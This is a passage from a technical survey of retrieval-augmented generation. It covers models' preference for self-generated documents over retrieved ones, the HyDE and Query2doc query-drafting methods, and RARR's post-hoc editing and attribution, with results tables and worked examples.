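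Averaged over the four models, these selected cases make up about a fifth of each dataset. Those where only the generated text was right account for 10.8% of Natural Questions and 12.6% of TriviaQA, and those where only the retrieved text was right account for 8.8% and 8.0%. On the other questions, the two texts led to equally good or equally bad answers, or an answer did not appear in its text. GPT-4's 725 lost questions are 5.9% of the full Natural Questions set, so choosing the right text every time would add about six points to its overall score. Each prompt contained only one text of each kind, whereas hybrid systems usually supply several.

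### Why models favour the generated text

One possible cause of the preference is the model's prior belief, since a document the model wrote may repeat the answer it would give from memory. To test this, Tan and colleagues kept only the questions on which the closed-book answer, the generated text and the retrieved text all gave different answers. The preference barely changed, with GPT-3.5's DiffGR at 0.68 on these questions and 0.66 before the filtering. GPT-3.5 gave its closed-book answer in fewer than 1% of cases. Tan and colleagues conclude that prior belief is not a key factor. On these questions, GPT-3.5 gave one wrong answer from memory and a different wrong answer in its own document, so it may have been guessing.

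Similarity to the question matters more. Tan and colleagues measured it by word overlap and by BERTScore, which compares meanings using a neural network. On TriviaQA questions where the retrieved text was right, the average word overlap with the question was 0.37 for generated text and 0.18 for retrieved text. When they sorted the questions into five groups by the size of this gap, the preference for generated text generally grew with the gap. This is only a correlation, because they tried to vary similarity directly but could not get models to write documents that answered a question without resembling it.

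One of their examples asks what the Allies in the First World War called the line that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. The generated document begins by restating the question with the wrong answer, "Westwall", and says that Germany built the line between 1936 and 1940, which is too late for that war. The retrieved passage has the right answer, the Hindenburg Line, but introduces it as the British name, "subsequently adopted by the rest of the Allies", so a reader has to connect the two statements. The passage then breaks off partway through a sentence about the Second World War.

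Broken passages are another cause that Tan and colleagues tested. A 100-word passage can begin or end mid-thought, while a generated document is complete. The researchers had the models write long documents and cut them to the length of a retrieved passage, either at the end of a sentence or wherever the limit fell. They kept only questions where the complete and the cut documents were about equally similar to the question. These are the DiffGR values on Natural Questions where the retrieved text was right:

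| Generated document | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Cut anywhere | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Removing the rest of the document weakened the preference a good deal, and cutting a sentence partway through weakened it only a little more. On TriviaQA, the effect was as strong for Llama 2 13B but small for GPT-3.5, whose preference value fell only from 0.64 to 0.58. Both models still favoured the generated text when the documents were cut.

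Better retrieval did not remove the preference either. Llama 2 7B had a DiffGR of 0.50 with Contriever's passages and 0.47 with passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer.

### Evidence from other models

The four models in that experiment date from 2023. Later studies have tested parts of the preference, but with different kinds of generated text.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, seem to contradict Tan and colleagues. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrite human-written passages, and put plausible wrong answers into some of the copies. Each model then chose between a human passage with the right answer and its own rewrite with a wrong one. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 followed the human passage 70.3% of the time, and Llama 2 81.4%.

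The difference probably comes from how the text was produced. A rewritten passage keeps the content of the original, so it is unlikely to resemble the question more closely. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 preferred passages written directly from a question and its answer over human-written passages 86% of the time, although both were correct. That result fits the similarity explanation, but the test used only 100 passages, and Llama 2 preferred the tailored passages only 38% of the time.

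Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, tested whether machine-written wording helps when there is no conflict between texts. They gave four open models five Wikipedia pages per question, at least one of which contained the answer, and rewrote the pages in 13 ways. Qwen 3.5 9B was right 81.3% of the time with the original pages, 81.2% with paraphrases by Llama 3.3 70B, and 80.8% with short summaries written to fit the question. It was still right 79.0% of the time with a method that deletes words until the text is incoherent. Accuracy depended mostly on whether the answer survived the rewriting. Every page in a prompt was rewritten the same way, so generated text never competed with the original. Fluency and closeness to the question may therefore matter mainly when two texts disagree.

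More recent commercial models do favor their own text. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) of the firm Graphite Growth tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on open-ended questions such as who the best Twitch streamers are. A model answered each question ten times from web pages. The researchers then had it expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the pages with the article, and repeated the process.

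At the start, GPT-5.2 named the same set of items in all ten answers for 3.0% of 101 such questions. This rose to 22.8% after a single swap and 88.1% after 20 rounds. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the pages would predict, even after Druck and Smith controlled for page quality. The experiment shows that one self-written document among five to ten can have far more than its share of influence. It can't show a model choosing a false document over a true one, because these questions have no single right answer.

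The line between generated and retrieved text is also less clear than it was in 2022, because the retrieved text in a hybrid prompt may itself be machine-written. Druck and Smith ran an AI-text detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions, and it flagged 38.9% of them in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Search may also favour machine-written pages. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) finds that word-matching retrievers rank a document higher when its mix of words is closer to the query's, whoever wrote it. Dense retrievers' preferences depend on their training data. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), Contriever strongly preferred human passages after training on human text and machine-written passages after training on machine-written text. Ordinary relevance training can have a similar effect.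 In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the retriever E5 leaned towards machine-written passages on 12 of 13 test sets after training on the search dataset MS MARCO.

### Fixes that researchers have measured

Reordering the prompt helps only slightly. When Tan and colleagues put the retrieved passage before the generated document instead of after it, GPT-3.5's DiffGR fell from 0.70 to 0.67 on Natural Questions and from 0.68 to 0.56 on TriviaQA.

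Repetition is also a problem in prompts with several generated documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) found that paraphrases of one argument can persuade a model more than independent evidence does. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places, each with a named source. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. Schuster and colleagues did not include a model's own draft among the sources, so the benefit of this fine-tuning for hybrid prompts remains untested.

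Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that any fixed preference between a model's memory and its context will fail somewhere. If a context is right with probability π, the average score of a fixed rule is

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is the score when the context is right and S(0) the score when it is wrong. This is a straight line, so a rule that does well at one end and badly at the other can't suit every collection of documents.

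The same reasoning applies to GPT-4's choice between generated and retrieved text. Let f be the share of disputed questions on which the generated text is right. If GPT-4's success rates stay constant at 91.34% when the generated text is right and 17.69% when it is wrong, its score is 91.34f + 17.69(1 − f). That beats both always following the generated text and always following the retrieved text only when f is between about 47% and 67%. On Natural Questions, f is 59.5%, which is inside this range. If f were below about 47%, always following the retrieved text would do better.

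To test their argument, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a set of questions about Wikidata facts in which only the context changes. The facts supplied with each question may be right, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the context scored 64 to 72 when it was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. GenRead, which ignores the context, scored close to zero in both cases.

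Detecting that the two sources disagree is not enough to fix this. The AdaCAD method gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average weight on wrong contexts was 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it did not, so the size of the disagreement did not show which source to trust. On questions that the model could answer from memory, it gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong contexts with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

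Pham Van and Tran's own system collects evidence about each source separately:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the facts in the context, marking each as confirming, contradicting or adding to them. It does this six times, and a note that recurs counts as more reliable.
2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true.
3. The model reads the question, the context and the notes, and states both what the context supports and what its own knowledge supports.
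4. A selector combines these with π, the user's estimate of how often contexts are right. It picks the most probable answer if that probability is above one half, and otherwise declines to answer.

The system scored 45.3 overall with Qwen3.5-35B, against 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 against 27.5 with Llama 3.1 8B. On questions where the context was wrong but Qwen knew the answer, it was right 8.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt that let it use its own knowledge, and 67.0% of the time with the notes. A model rarely favors what it knows over a conflicting text in the prompt, but it is more likely to do so when that knowledge is written down. A false draft can sway the model for the same reason, so the system attaches a probability to each note.

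The method needs a reasonable estimate of π. Pham Van and Tran set π to the true share in the tests where it beat every other method across different mixtures of right and wrong contexts. The method also gives no gain on questions where the model doesn't know enough to write a useful note.

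## HyDE: using a drafted passage as the search query

*Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings, which searches with a generated draft and then discards it. When a generated document stays in the final prompt, the model can follow a fluent mistake in it over a correct passage. In HyDE, a false statement in the draft can do harm only by changing which documents the search returns.

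### Why a question can lie far from its answer

The question "Who designed the Kestrel Street Library?" is six words long and contains no date or architect, while the entry that answers it is declarative prose that gives both. Because the two texts look so different, a dense retriever may not place their vectors close together unless it has been trained to.

DPR learns to match questions to passages from labelled pairs. Contriever learns only from spans of documents, so it is good at judging whether two pieces of prose belong together, but a bare question does not resemble its training text. Gao and colleagues point out that a retriever cannot learn relevance directly without labelled examples.

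HyDE replaces the comparison between question and passage with one that Contriever already handles, between one passage and another.

### Averaging the drafts with the question

1. InstructGPT receives the instruction "Please write a passage to answer the question" and the question. It writes N passages, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Contriever turns each passage, and the question itself, into a vector.
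3. HyDE averages the N + 1 vectors.
4. The retriever returns the real passages whose vectors have the highest dot product with that average.

If f is the encoder, q the question and d̂₁ to d̂_N the drafts, the search vector is

v = [f(d̂₁) + … + f(d̂_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

The dot product of an average is the average of the dot products. A passage's score is therefore the mean of its similarity to the question and its similarity to each draft, which makes the effect of a wrong draft easy to work out. Here are invented similarities for the Kestrel Street Library example:

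| Text compared with the entries | Library entry | Entry on Edwin Pell |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A draft naming Thornbury | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A draft naming Pell | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Searching with the Pell draft alone ranks the Pell entry first. Averaging that draft with the question scores the library entry 0.65 and the Pell entry 0.55, so the correct entry, the library one, ranks first. With four drafts that all name Pell, the question makes up only a fifth of the average, and the Pell entry ranks first again, at 0.70 to 0.68. Extra drafts correct a mistake only if the model makes a different mistake each time.

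Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to lose some of the draft's invented details but keep its topic, because a fixed-length vector can't hold every detail of a passage. They did not test this on drafts with known errors. They also assume that the question has a single meaning, because the average of the vectors for two different readings may be close to neither.

### Query2doc: adding the draft to a keyword query

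BM25 has no vectors to average, so Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Query2doc*, add the draft to the query as text. Their prompt shows the model four examples and asks for a passage that answers the query. Because a passage is much longer than a question, its words would swamp the question's, and Query2doc therefore repeats the question five times:

new query = question × 5 + draft

For dense retrievers, it joins one copy of the question to the draft and encodes them as a single text.

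Repeating the question matters when the draft is wrong. The Pell draft from the earlier example shares "Kestrel", "Street" and "Library" with the right entry, and "Marlowe", "Bay" and "waterfront" with the wrong one. Without the question, each of the six words counts once. With five copies of the question placed before the draft, the three words from the library's name count six times each and the other three still count once.

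### The original results

Both papers used the same InstructGPT model and tested it on the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 and 2020, which are small sets of web queries with human relevance judgements. The score is nDCG@10, which rates the top ten results on a scale of 0 to 100 and gives more credit to relevant passages near the top.

| Retriever and query | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
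| BM25, question | 51.2 | 47.7 |
| BM25, draft only | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| BM25, question and draft (Query2doc) | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Contriever, question | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| Contriever, HyDE | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Contriever trained on labelled pairs, question | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| Contriever trained on labelled pairs, HyDE | 67.4 | 63.5 |

Without further training, HyDE brought Contriever's performance close to that of a version trained on about half a million labelled web searches. It also beat plain Contriever on all six of the smaller collections Gao and colleagues tested. The largest gain was on TREC-COVID, where the score rose from 27.3 to 59.3, only about equal to BM25's 59.5. In Japanese, HyDE raised a different ranking score from 19.5 to 30.7.

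These gains shrank with stronger retrievers or weaker drafting models. With Google's 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 writing the drafts, HyDE lowered the trained Contriever's 2019 score from 62.1 to 60.2. Query2doc added only 0.6 points for E5, a strong dense retriever, on the same test, and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it lowered the score by 2.9 points. Wang and colleagues also found that the model call took more than two seconds and that the longer query raised BM25's search time from 16 to 177 milliseconds.

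### Drafts that already contain the evidence

The 2022 explanation for why HyDE works was that a draft only needs to look like a relevant document. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, suggested that the model may instead be writing out the evidence from memory, since Wikipedia and the web supply both the test sets' evidence and the models' training data. Finding a passage is easy when the model can already reproduce it, so benchmarks made of such searches would overstate how well HyDE works on new or obscure subjects.

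They tested this on fact checking, where the query is a claim and the system retrieves evidence and then rules on the claim. FEVER has 6,666 claims checked against Wikipedia, SciFact 693 against research abstracts, and AVeriTeC 3,563 against web pages. Seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o-mini, wrote one HyDE draft per claim, and the researchers repeated everything eight times. They then sorted the drafts:

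1. Split the draft into sentences and drop any that merely repeat the claim.
2. Pair every remaining sentence with every piece of gold evidence, meaning the evidence that human annotators selected or wrote.
3. Ask GPT-4o-mini whether the evidence entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Call the claim matched if the evidence entails at least one sentence.

The share of matched claims under HyDE ranged from 27.6% (Gemini 1.5 Flash on SciFact) to 83.5% (GPT-4o-mini on FEVER). Two of the researchers also sorted 500 AVeriTeC claims by hand and got similar shares.

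With GPT-4o-mini, HyDE raised Recall@5 on FEVER from 26.8 to 37.3. Recall@5 is the share of the gold evidence that appears in the top five results. It was 40.0 on matched claims but 23.4 on unmatched claims, below the 26.8 that plain Contriever scored without a draft. Verdict accuracy improved less, from 53.1 to 55.6 out of 100. Yoon and colleagues conclude that drafts help consistently only when they contain the evidence.

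### The missing baseline

The figure of 26.8 covers all the claims, while 23.4 covers only the unmatched ones, which may be harder to find evidence for with any query. A fair test would run plain Contriever on the same unmatched claims. The paper's appendix repeats the split for the other models, for ten results instead of five, and for the hand-sorted claims, but doesn't report that baseline.

HyDE's apparent loss on the unmatched 16.5% of claims could be entirely due to those claims being harder. If HyDE had no effect on them, plain Contriever would also score 23.4 there, and it would need 27.5 on the matched claims to average 26.8. A difference in difficulty of about four points would therefore explain the loss. The gain on matched claims is better supported. Even if plain Contriever had scored zero on the unmatched claims, it would have scored 32.1 on the matched ones, below HyDE's 40.0.

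The results for all seven models on FEVER also suggest that the unmatched claims differ in difficulty:

| Drafting model | Share of claims matched | Recall@5, matched | Recall@5, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.5% | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.0% | 40.3 | 26.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77.8% | 39.9 | 25.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 39.5 | 29.2 |
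| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.7% | 44.3 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.2% | 37.1 | 30.1 |

The more claims a model matches, the worse the search does on the rest, as one would expect if models match the easy claims first and leave the hard ones. For four of the seven models, the unmatched drafts still beat the 26.8 baseline. The study therefore shows that recalled evidence accounts for much of HyDE's gain on these sets, but not that drafts without it are useless.

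A match does not prove that a model memorised the test set. A model that knows when Ruth Bader Ginsburg died is using ordinary parametric knowledge, which a search system may as well use. Yoon and colleagues make no causal claim about training data. Their result matters most for predicting how HyDE will perform on a company's internal documents, since a FEVER score would be a poor guide.

### Questions the model can't answer

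Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, ran the baseline that the leakage study lacks. They first asked Llama 3 8B each question directly and split the questions by whether it knew the answer. They then searched with and without a Query2doc draft from the same model, separately for each group. These are the changes in nDCG@10 that the draft made:

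| Test set | BM25, answer unknown | BM25, answer known | Contriever, answer unknown | Contriever, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +7.4 | +9.4 | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| TriviaQA | +3.2 | +3.9 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| MS MARCO (web queries) | −1.1 | +4.0 | −14.1 | −8.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | +1.6 | +1.1 | −10.0 | −1.9 |

When the model didn't know the answer, its drafts still helped BM25 on three of the four sets, so a draft can supply useful vocabulary without supplying the fact. Those drafts hurt Contriever on every set. The harm may be smaller under HyDE itself, which averages the vectors of the question and draft, whereas Abe and colleagues gave Contriever the two as one joined text.

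These baselines also weaken the idea that unfamiliar questions are harder to search for. Plain Contriever scored 41.7 on the Natural Questions items that Llama could not answer and 39.8 on those it could. Unfamiliar questions were clearly harder only on TriviaQA. The unmatched FEVER claims may differ because they come from a different task and were sorted differently, but nobody has measured whether they do.

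Ambiguous questions cause a separate problem, because the model tends to pick one reading. On AmbigDocs, where several people or things share a name, Contriever found 72.8% of the relevant documents in its top 100 for questions with four or more readings. Adding a drafted passage lowered that figure by 25.5 points. For questions with two or three readings, the figure fell by 17.0 points from 88.7%. BM25's results barely changed in either case. When Abe and colleagues counted only the documents for one reading at a time, the drafts generally helped or did no harm for the best-known reading but stopped helping for obscure ones. HyDE's formula assumes a single meaning, so it doesn't cover this case.

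None of these experiments covers subjects that arose after the drafting model was trained. Gao and colleagues suggest that a search service should train an ordinary retriever as its logs grow and send only uncommon and emerging queries to HyDE. The results with Contriever are evidence against this advice, because the model is most likely to guess on those queries.

### How a wrong name misdirects the search

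Query drift occurs when added words move a search away from what the user asked, as *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) explains. Names cause much of this drift. Surnames are rare words, which BM25 weights heavily, so a draft that credits Edwin Pell strongly matches every page about Pell. In a dense retriever, the same name moves the draft's vector towards those pages.

Abe and colleagues found evidence for this by separating "what" and "who" questions from "how" questions in MS MARCO. When the model lacked the answer, Query2doc drafts did no better than the plain question on "what" and "who", but they improved BM25 on "how". Instructions rarely depend on a name, so an error does less harm to the search. A method that only rewords the question, without trying to answer it, never fell below the baseline on either type.

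A wrong date in a draft does little damage to the search when the names around it are right. Wang and colleagues show a draft about the theme song of the television series *Monk* that names the right song and singer, Randy Newman, but says the series adopted the song in 2002 instead of 2003. The search for the singer still works. An unmatched draft in the leakage study has a worse error. It agrees with the claim that deaths in the United States in 2020 were in line with the previous five years. The evidence shows far more deaths in 2020, and a search vector built from the draft probably lies nearer to articles about ordinary years than to that evidence.

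The number of wrong words in a draft seems to matter less than which words they are. Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, counted the words in each draft that appear in no document judged relevant. HyDE drafts added an average of 57.5 such words per query, and Query2doc drafts added 27.8. Their own filter cut the number to about five, yet its rankings were statistically indistinguishable from HyDE's. The harmful words are real names that occur in the wrong documents, because they raise those documents' BM25 scores, while made-up words that no document contains add nothing to any score.

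A wrong guess can also skew search results toward passages that match it when a system searches with a short draft answer, as CounterRefine does, or when a search agent bases its queries on a wrong hypothesis.

### HyDE with stronger retrievers

Jaiswal and colleagues also tested SPLADE, a neural retriever that learns how much weight to give each word. HyDE lowered its nDCG@10 from 73.1 to 61.6 on the 2019 TREC queries and from 72.0 to 59.4 on the 2020 queries. Their Contriever results also differ from the original ones. On FiQA, a set of finance questions, Gao and colleagues found that HyDE raised plain Contriever's score from 24.5 to 27.3. In the 2026 test, Contriever started at 32.9, the same score that Gao and colleagues report for the trained version, and HyDE lowered it to 30.7. The weaker results may be partly due to Gemma 2 9B, which wrote the newer drafts and is much smaller than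 InstructGPT.

The loss can carry through to the final answer. In *Decide Then Retrieve*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared HyDE with standard RAG on five question sets, using the dense retriever bge and giving the reader three passages. HyDE lowered average exact match from 35.8 to 34.7 with Qwen2.5 7B as both drafter and reader, and from 38.8 to 36.9 with the 72B version. The smaller model gained a point on Natural Questions but lost 3.5 on HotpotQA. HyDE also cut Recall@3 on HotpotQA from 61.9% to 49.9%. HotpotQA questions need facts from two pages, and a single draft probably matches both only if the model guesses the link between them.

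HyDE can hurt retrieval even when the drafted passage contains nothing false, if its style doesn't match the indexed text. *AstroGenesis* (2026) reports that HyDE lowered Recall@10 from 0.803 to 0.744 on a benchmark of questions about single astrophysics papers. The likely reason is that the drafted passages resemble abstracts, while the index holds detailed body text about observations and measurements. In another setting from the same study, HyDE made almost no difference.

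### Keeping the original question in the search

Several recent systems limit the damage from a bad draft by also using the original question. The biomedical question-answering system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) offers HyDE as an option, sending the HyDE vector to its dense retriever and the original question to BM25. *When More Reformulations Hurt* adds a reranker that scores documents against the original question, regardless of which text retrieved them. *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026) avoids drafting. Its model reads the top results of an ordinary search, discards the irrelevant ones, and takes extra query words from the rest, so every added word appears in the collection.

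Chen, Qi and colleagues search twice, fetching five passages with the question and five with the draft. They score each passage by adding the angle between its vector and the question's to the angle between its vector and the draft's, then keep the three passages with the lowest totals. Compared with standard RAG, this raised Recall@3 on HotpotQA from 61.9% to 62.7% and average exact match with the 7-billion-parameter model from 35.8 to 37.8. The joint scoring seems essential, since always taking two passages from the question search and one from the draft search scored only 34.4.

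*Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reverses HyDE's approach with a method called HyPE. A model writes questions for each passage while the system builds its index, so the search compares one question with another. On a question set called RAG-12000, this raised Recall@10 from 56.1% to 84.6%, while HyDE reached 55.6%. Neither method beat a plain search on MS MARCO, probably because that dataset's short passages already share many words with the queries. HyPE needs no draft answer at search time, so the model cannot put a wrong name into the query.

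## RARR: drafting a passage, then searching the web to correct it

RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision; Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) keeps its draft and uses the search to correct it, whereas HyDE discards its draft after the search. RARR takes a passage written by any language model, finds web pages that bear on its claims, edits the claims those pages contradict, and returns the passage with its sources. It applies draft-then-check to several sentences instead of a short answer.

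### From draft to sourced passage

RARR uses the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model for every step except searching and choosing snippets. Each prompt contains a few worked examples. One starts from a passage stating that the nose switches between nostrils, that it does so about every 45 minutes during sleep, that this prevents a buildup of mucus, and that it is called the nasal cycle.

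1. **Questions.** PaLM writes questions about everything in the passage that needs checking. In the example, they ask whether the nose switches, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. RARR runs this step three times and pools the questions.
2. **Search.** Each question goes to Google, and RARR fetches five pages for it.
3. **Snippets.** RARR cuts the pages into overlapping windows of four sentences. A smaller model scores each window against the question, and RARR keeps the best one.
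4. **Agreement check.** PaLM reads the passage, one question and its snippet, and writes down the answer that each text implies. On how often the nostrils switch, the passage implies 45 minutes. The snippet, which cites a small 2016 study, implies about two hours.
5. **Edit.** If the two answers disagree, PaLM names the wrong words and rewrites the passage with as little change as possible, so "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". If they agree, the passage stays as it is. The next snippet then meets the edited version.
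6. **Size limit.** RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the passage.
7. **Attribution report.** RARR returns the passage with at most five snippets.

For the report, RARR picks the set of snippets A that maximises

Σᵢ max S(qᵢ, e), with the maximum taken over the snippets e in A

where S(qᵢ, e) is the relevance of snippet e to question qᵢ. A set scores well if every question has at least one good snippet.

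The corrected sentence in the example still begins "When you sleep", although the snippet gives an overall average and doesn't mention sleep. The question didn't mention sleep either, so the check compared two figures that may describe different things.

### Attribution and preservation

Attribution is the share of sentences in the passage that the snippets fully support. A human annotator reads each sentence in context and decides whether it would be true with "According to these sources" in front of it. For development, Gao and colleagues used an automatic version, in which a model estimates the probability that a snippet entails the sentence.

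Preservation measures how much of the draft survives. If x is the draft and y the revision,

preservation = intent(x, y) × max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Here intent is 1 if annotators judge that the revision completely keeps the purpose of the draft, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn x into y. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" takes seven edits, so in a 170-character passage preservation is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96.

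An editor could score 100% on attribution by replacing the draft with a retrieved web page, since the page supports itself, or 100% on preservation by changing nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore combine attribution (A) and preservation (P) in a harmonic mean, 2AP / (A + P), which is low when either one is low.

### Results against two other editors

The tests used six sets of 150 passages, each written by one model for one dataset. PaLM and GPT-3 wrote long answers to Natural Questions and reasoning chains for StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions need several facts. LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, and GPT-3 answered the last question in conversations from the QReCC dataset.

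RARR's two competitors also revise text using evidence. EFEC is a 2021 editor trained on Wikipedia sentences, and Gao and colleagues gave it RARR's snippets. LaMDA learned from human annotations to search and then revise its own replies, so it ran its own search. Each cell gives attribution after editing, preservation, and the harmonic mean:

| Editor | PaLM, Natural Questions | PaLM, StrategyQA | LaMDA, QReCC |
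|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, RARR's snippets attached | 35.4 / 100 / 52.3 | 24.5 / 100 / 39.4 | 13.2 / 100 / 23.3 |
| EFEC | 48.3 / 10.4 / 17.1 | 51.7 / 3.8 / 7.1 | 48.7 / 23.7 / 31.9 |
| LaMDA | 30.4 / 21.1 / 24.9 | 27.0 / 33.7 / 30.0 | 27.1 / 12.0 / 16.6 |
| RARR | 43.4 / 83.1 / 57.0 | 31.5 / 84.6 / 45.9 | 28.3 / 78.1 / 41.5 |

The first row, which is not in the paper, combines the attribution score of the unedited passages with a preservation score of 100. It shows that a system can also do well on the harmonic mean without correcting anything. On Natural Questions, attaching sources and changing nothing scores 52.3, far above EFEC and LaMDA and only 4.7 points below RARR. RARR's editing raises the score much more on QReCC, where few of the original sentences had support.

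EFEC gets the highest attribution by deleting claims. One draft said who headed an Indian pay commission, that it began in 2014, and that it reported in 2016. EFEC reduced this to one sentence saying that the commission began in 2014, which the evidence fully supports. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and left the rest alone. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the other two editors were not designed to preserve the text.

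RARR raised attribution by 7 to 15 points and kept the draft's intent in at least 90% of passages. After the check, more than half of the sentences on Natural Questions still lacked full support. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of those passages by hand until every sentence had support and kept 88% of the text, so fixing the remaining errors did not require heavy rewriting.

PaLM also extracted a short answer from each revised passage. RARR's edits raised accuracy by roughly 5% on Natural Questions, but every editor lowered it slightly on StrategyQA, by up to 2.6%.

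### Where the edits go wrong

RARR did best on names and numbers. For example, it corrected the songwriter of "If She Knew What She Wants" from Henry Roth to Jules Shear. It left 90% of well-supported passages on Natural Questions unchanged.

Some of RARR's wrong edits came from irrelevant snippets. One draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search returned a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR replaced NBC with MeTV. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues count the same kind of harm in short answers.

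An edit can also leave the passage inconsistent. One reasoning chain said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion. Each edit fixes one claim, and no later step checks the whole argument, which may partly explain the lower accuracy on StrategyQA.

Without the agreement check, PaLM edited the draft after every snippet. It changed more of the text, and automatic attribution on Natural Questions fell from 54.9 to 50.6. In one case, a draft said that ocean currents brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, and the editor replaced the currents with ships' ballast water, which was mentioned in a general snippet about invasive species.

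The wording of the query also matters. Gao and colleagues tried searching with each sentence of the draft instead of a question, which scored almost as well (67.8 against 68.1 on the combined automatic measure). But when they removed Wikipedia from the search results, sentences scored 60.3 and questions 64.3. Searching with a sentence also tends to find pages that agree with it. When a draft claimed that California produces the most peaches, searching with that sentence found an article that repeated the claim. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that put South Carolina first.

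RARR hardly helps with some kinds of text. On summaries of news articles, it lowered automatic attribution from 18.3 to 16.9, because a question about where a little-known man lives may return pages about a different man with the same name. Obvious statements are also hard to attribute, since few web pages state, for example, that video games require electricity.

### What a check after writing cannot catch

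RARR checks a claim only if it generates a question about it. Gao and colleagues inspected 40 passages by hand and found that the questions missed part of the text in fewer than 20% of them. RARR usually keeps a claim even when its search finds no support for it.

Omissions are harder for RARR to find because all its questions come from the draft. Suppose a model drafts "Ada Thornbury designed the Kestrel Street Library, which opened in 1931." RARR would generate questions about who designed the library and when it opened, and the library entry would confirm both answers. The entry also mentions a reading room that Edwin Pell added in 1958, but the agreement check only detects disagreement, so RARR would not add the reading room to the draft. A model that read the entry before writing might have included it.

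RARR counts a sentence as supported if one source backs it, even if others contradict it, so a supported sentence can still be false. Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" for this reason.

A source that supports a sentence does not show where the sentence came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the document had no influence on the answer. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. RARR does this by design, because it writes the draft before it searches for sources.

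Searching first doesn't rule out post-rationalization. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B answer questions from five retrieved passages, citing one passage per sentence. They then copied four words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited and reran the prompt. In one case, the model had cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode.

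The citation moved like this for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on a dataset based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test shows that the model sometimes picks citations by matching words, but not that those answers came from memory.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

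The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of methods that use outside evidence retrieve it before writing, while 18% write first and find evidence afterwards.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods that write citations along with the answer and four that add them to finished text. Seven of the eight methods used Llama 3.1 8B. Two annotators rated 100 outputs for each method and dataset. Every claim had proper support in 78% of outputs with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of outputs with citations written along with the answer. Annotators found citations that were made up or outside the reference collection in 37% of outputs with citations added afterwards and 41% of the others.

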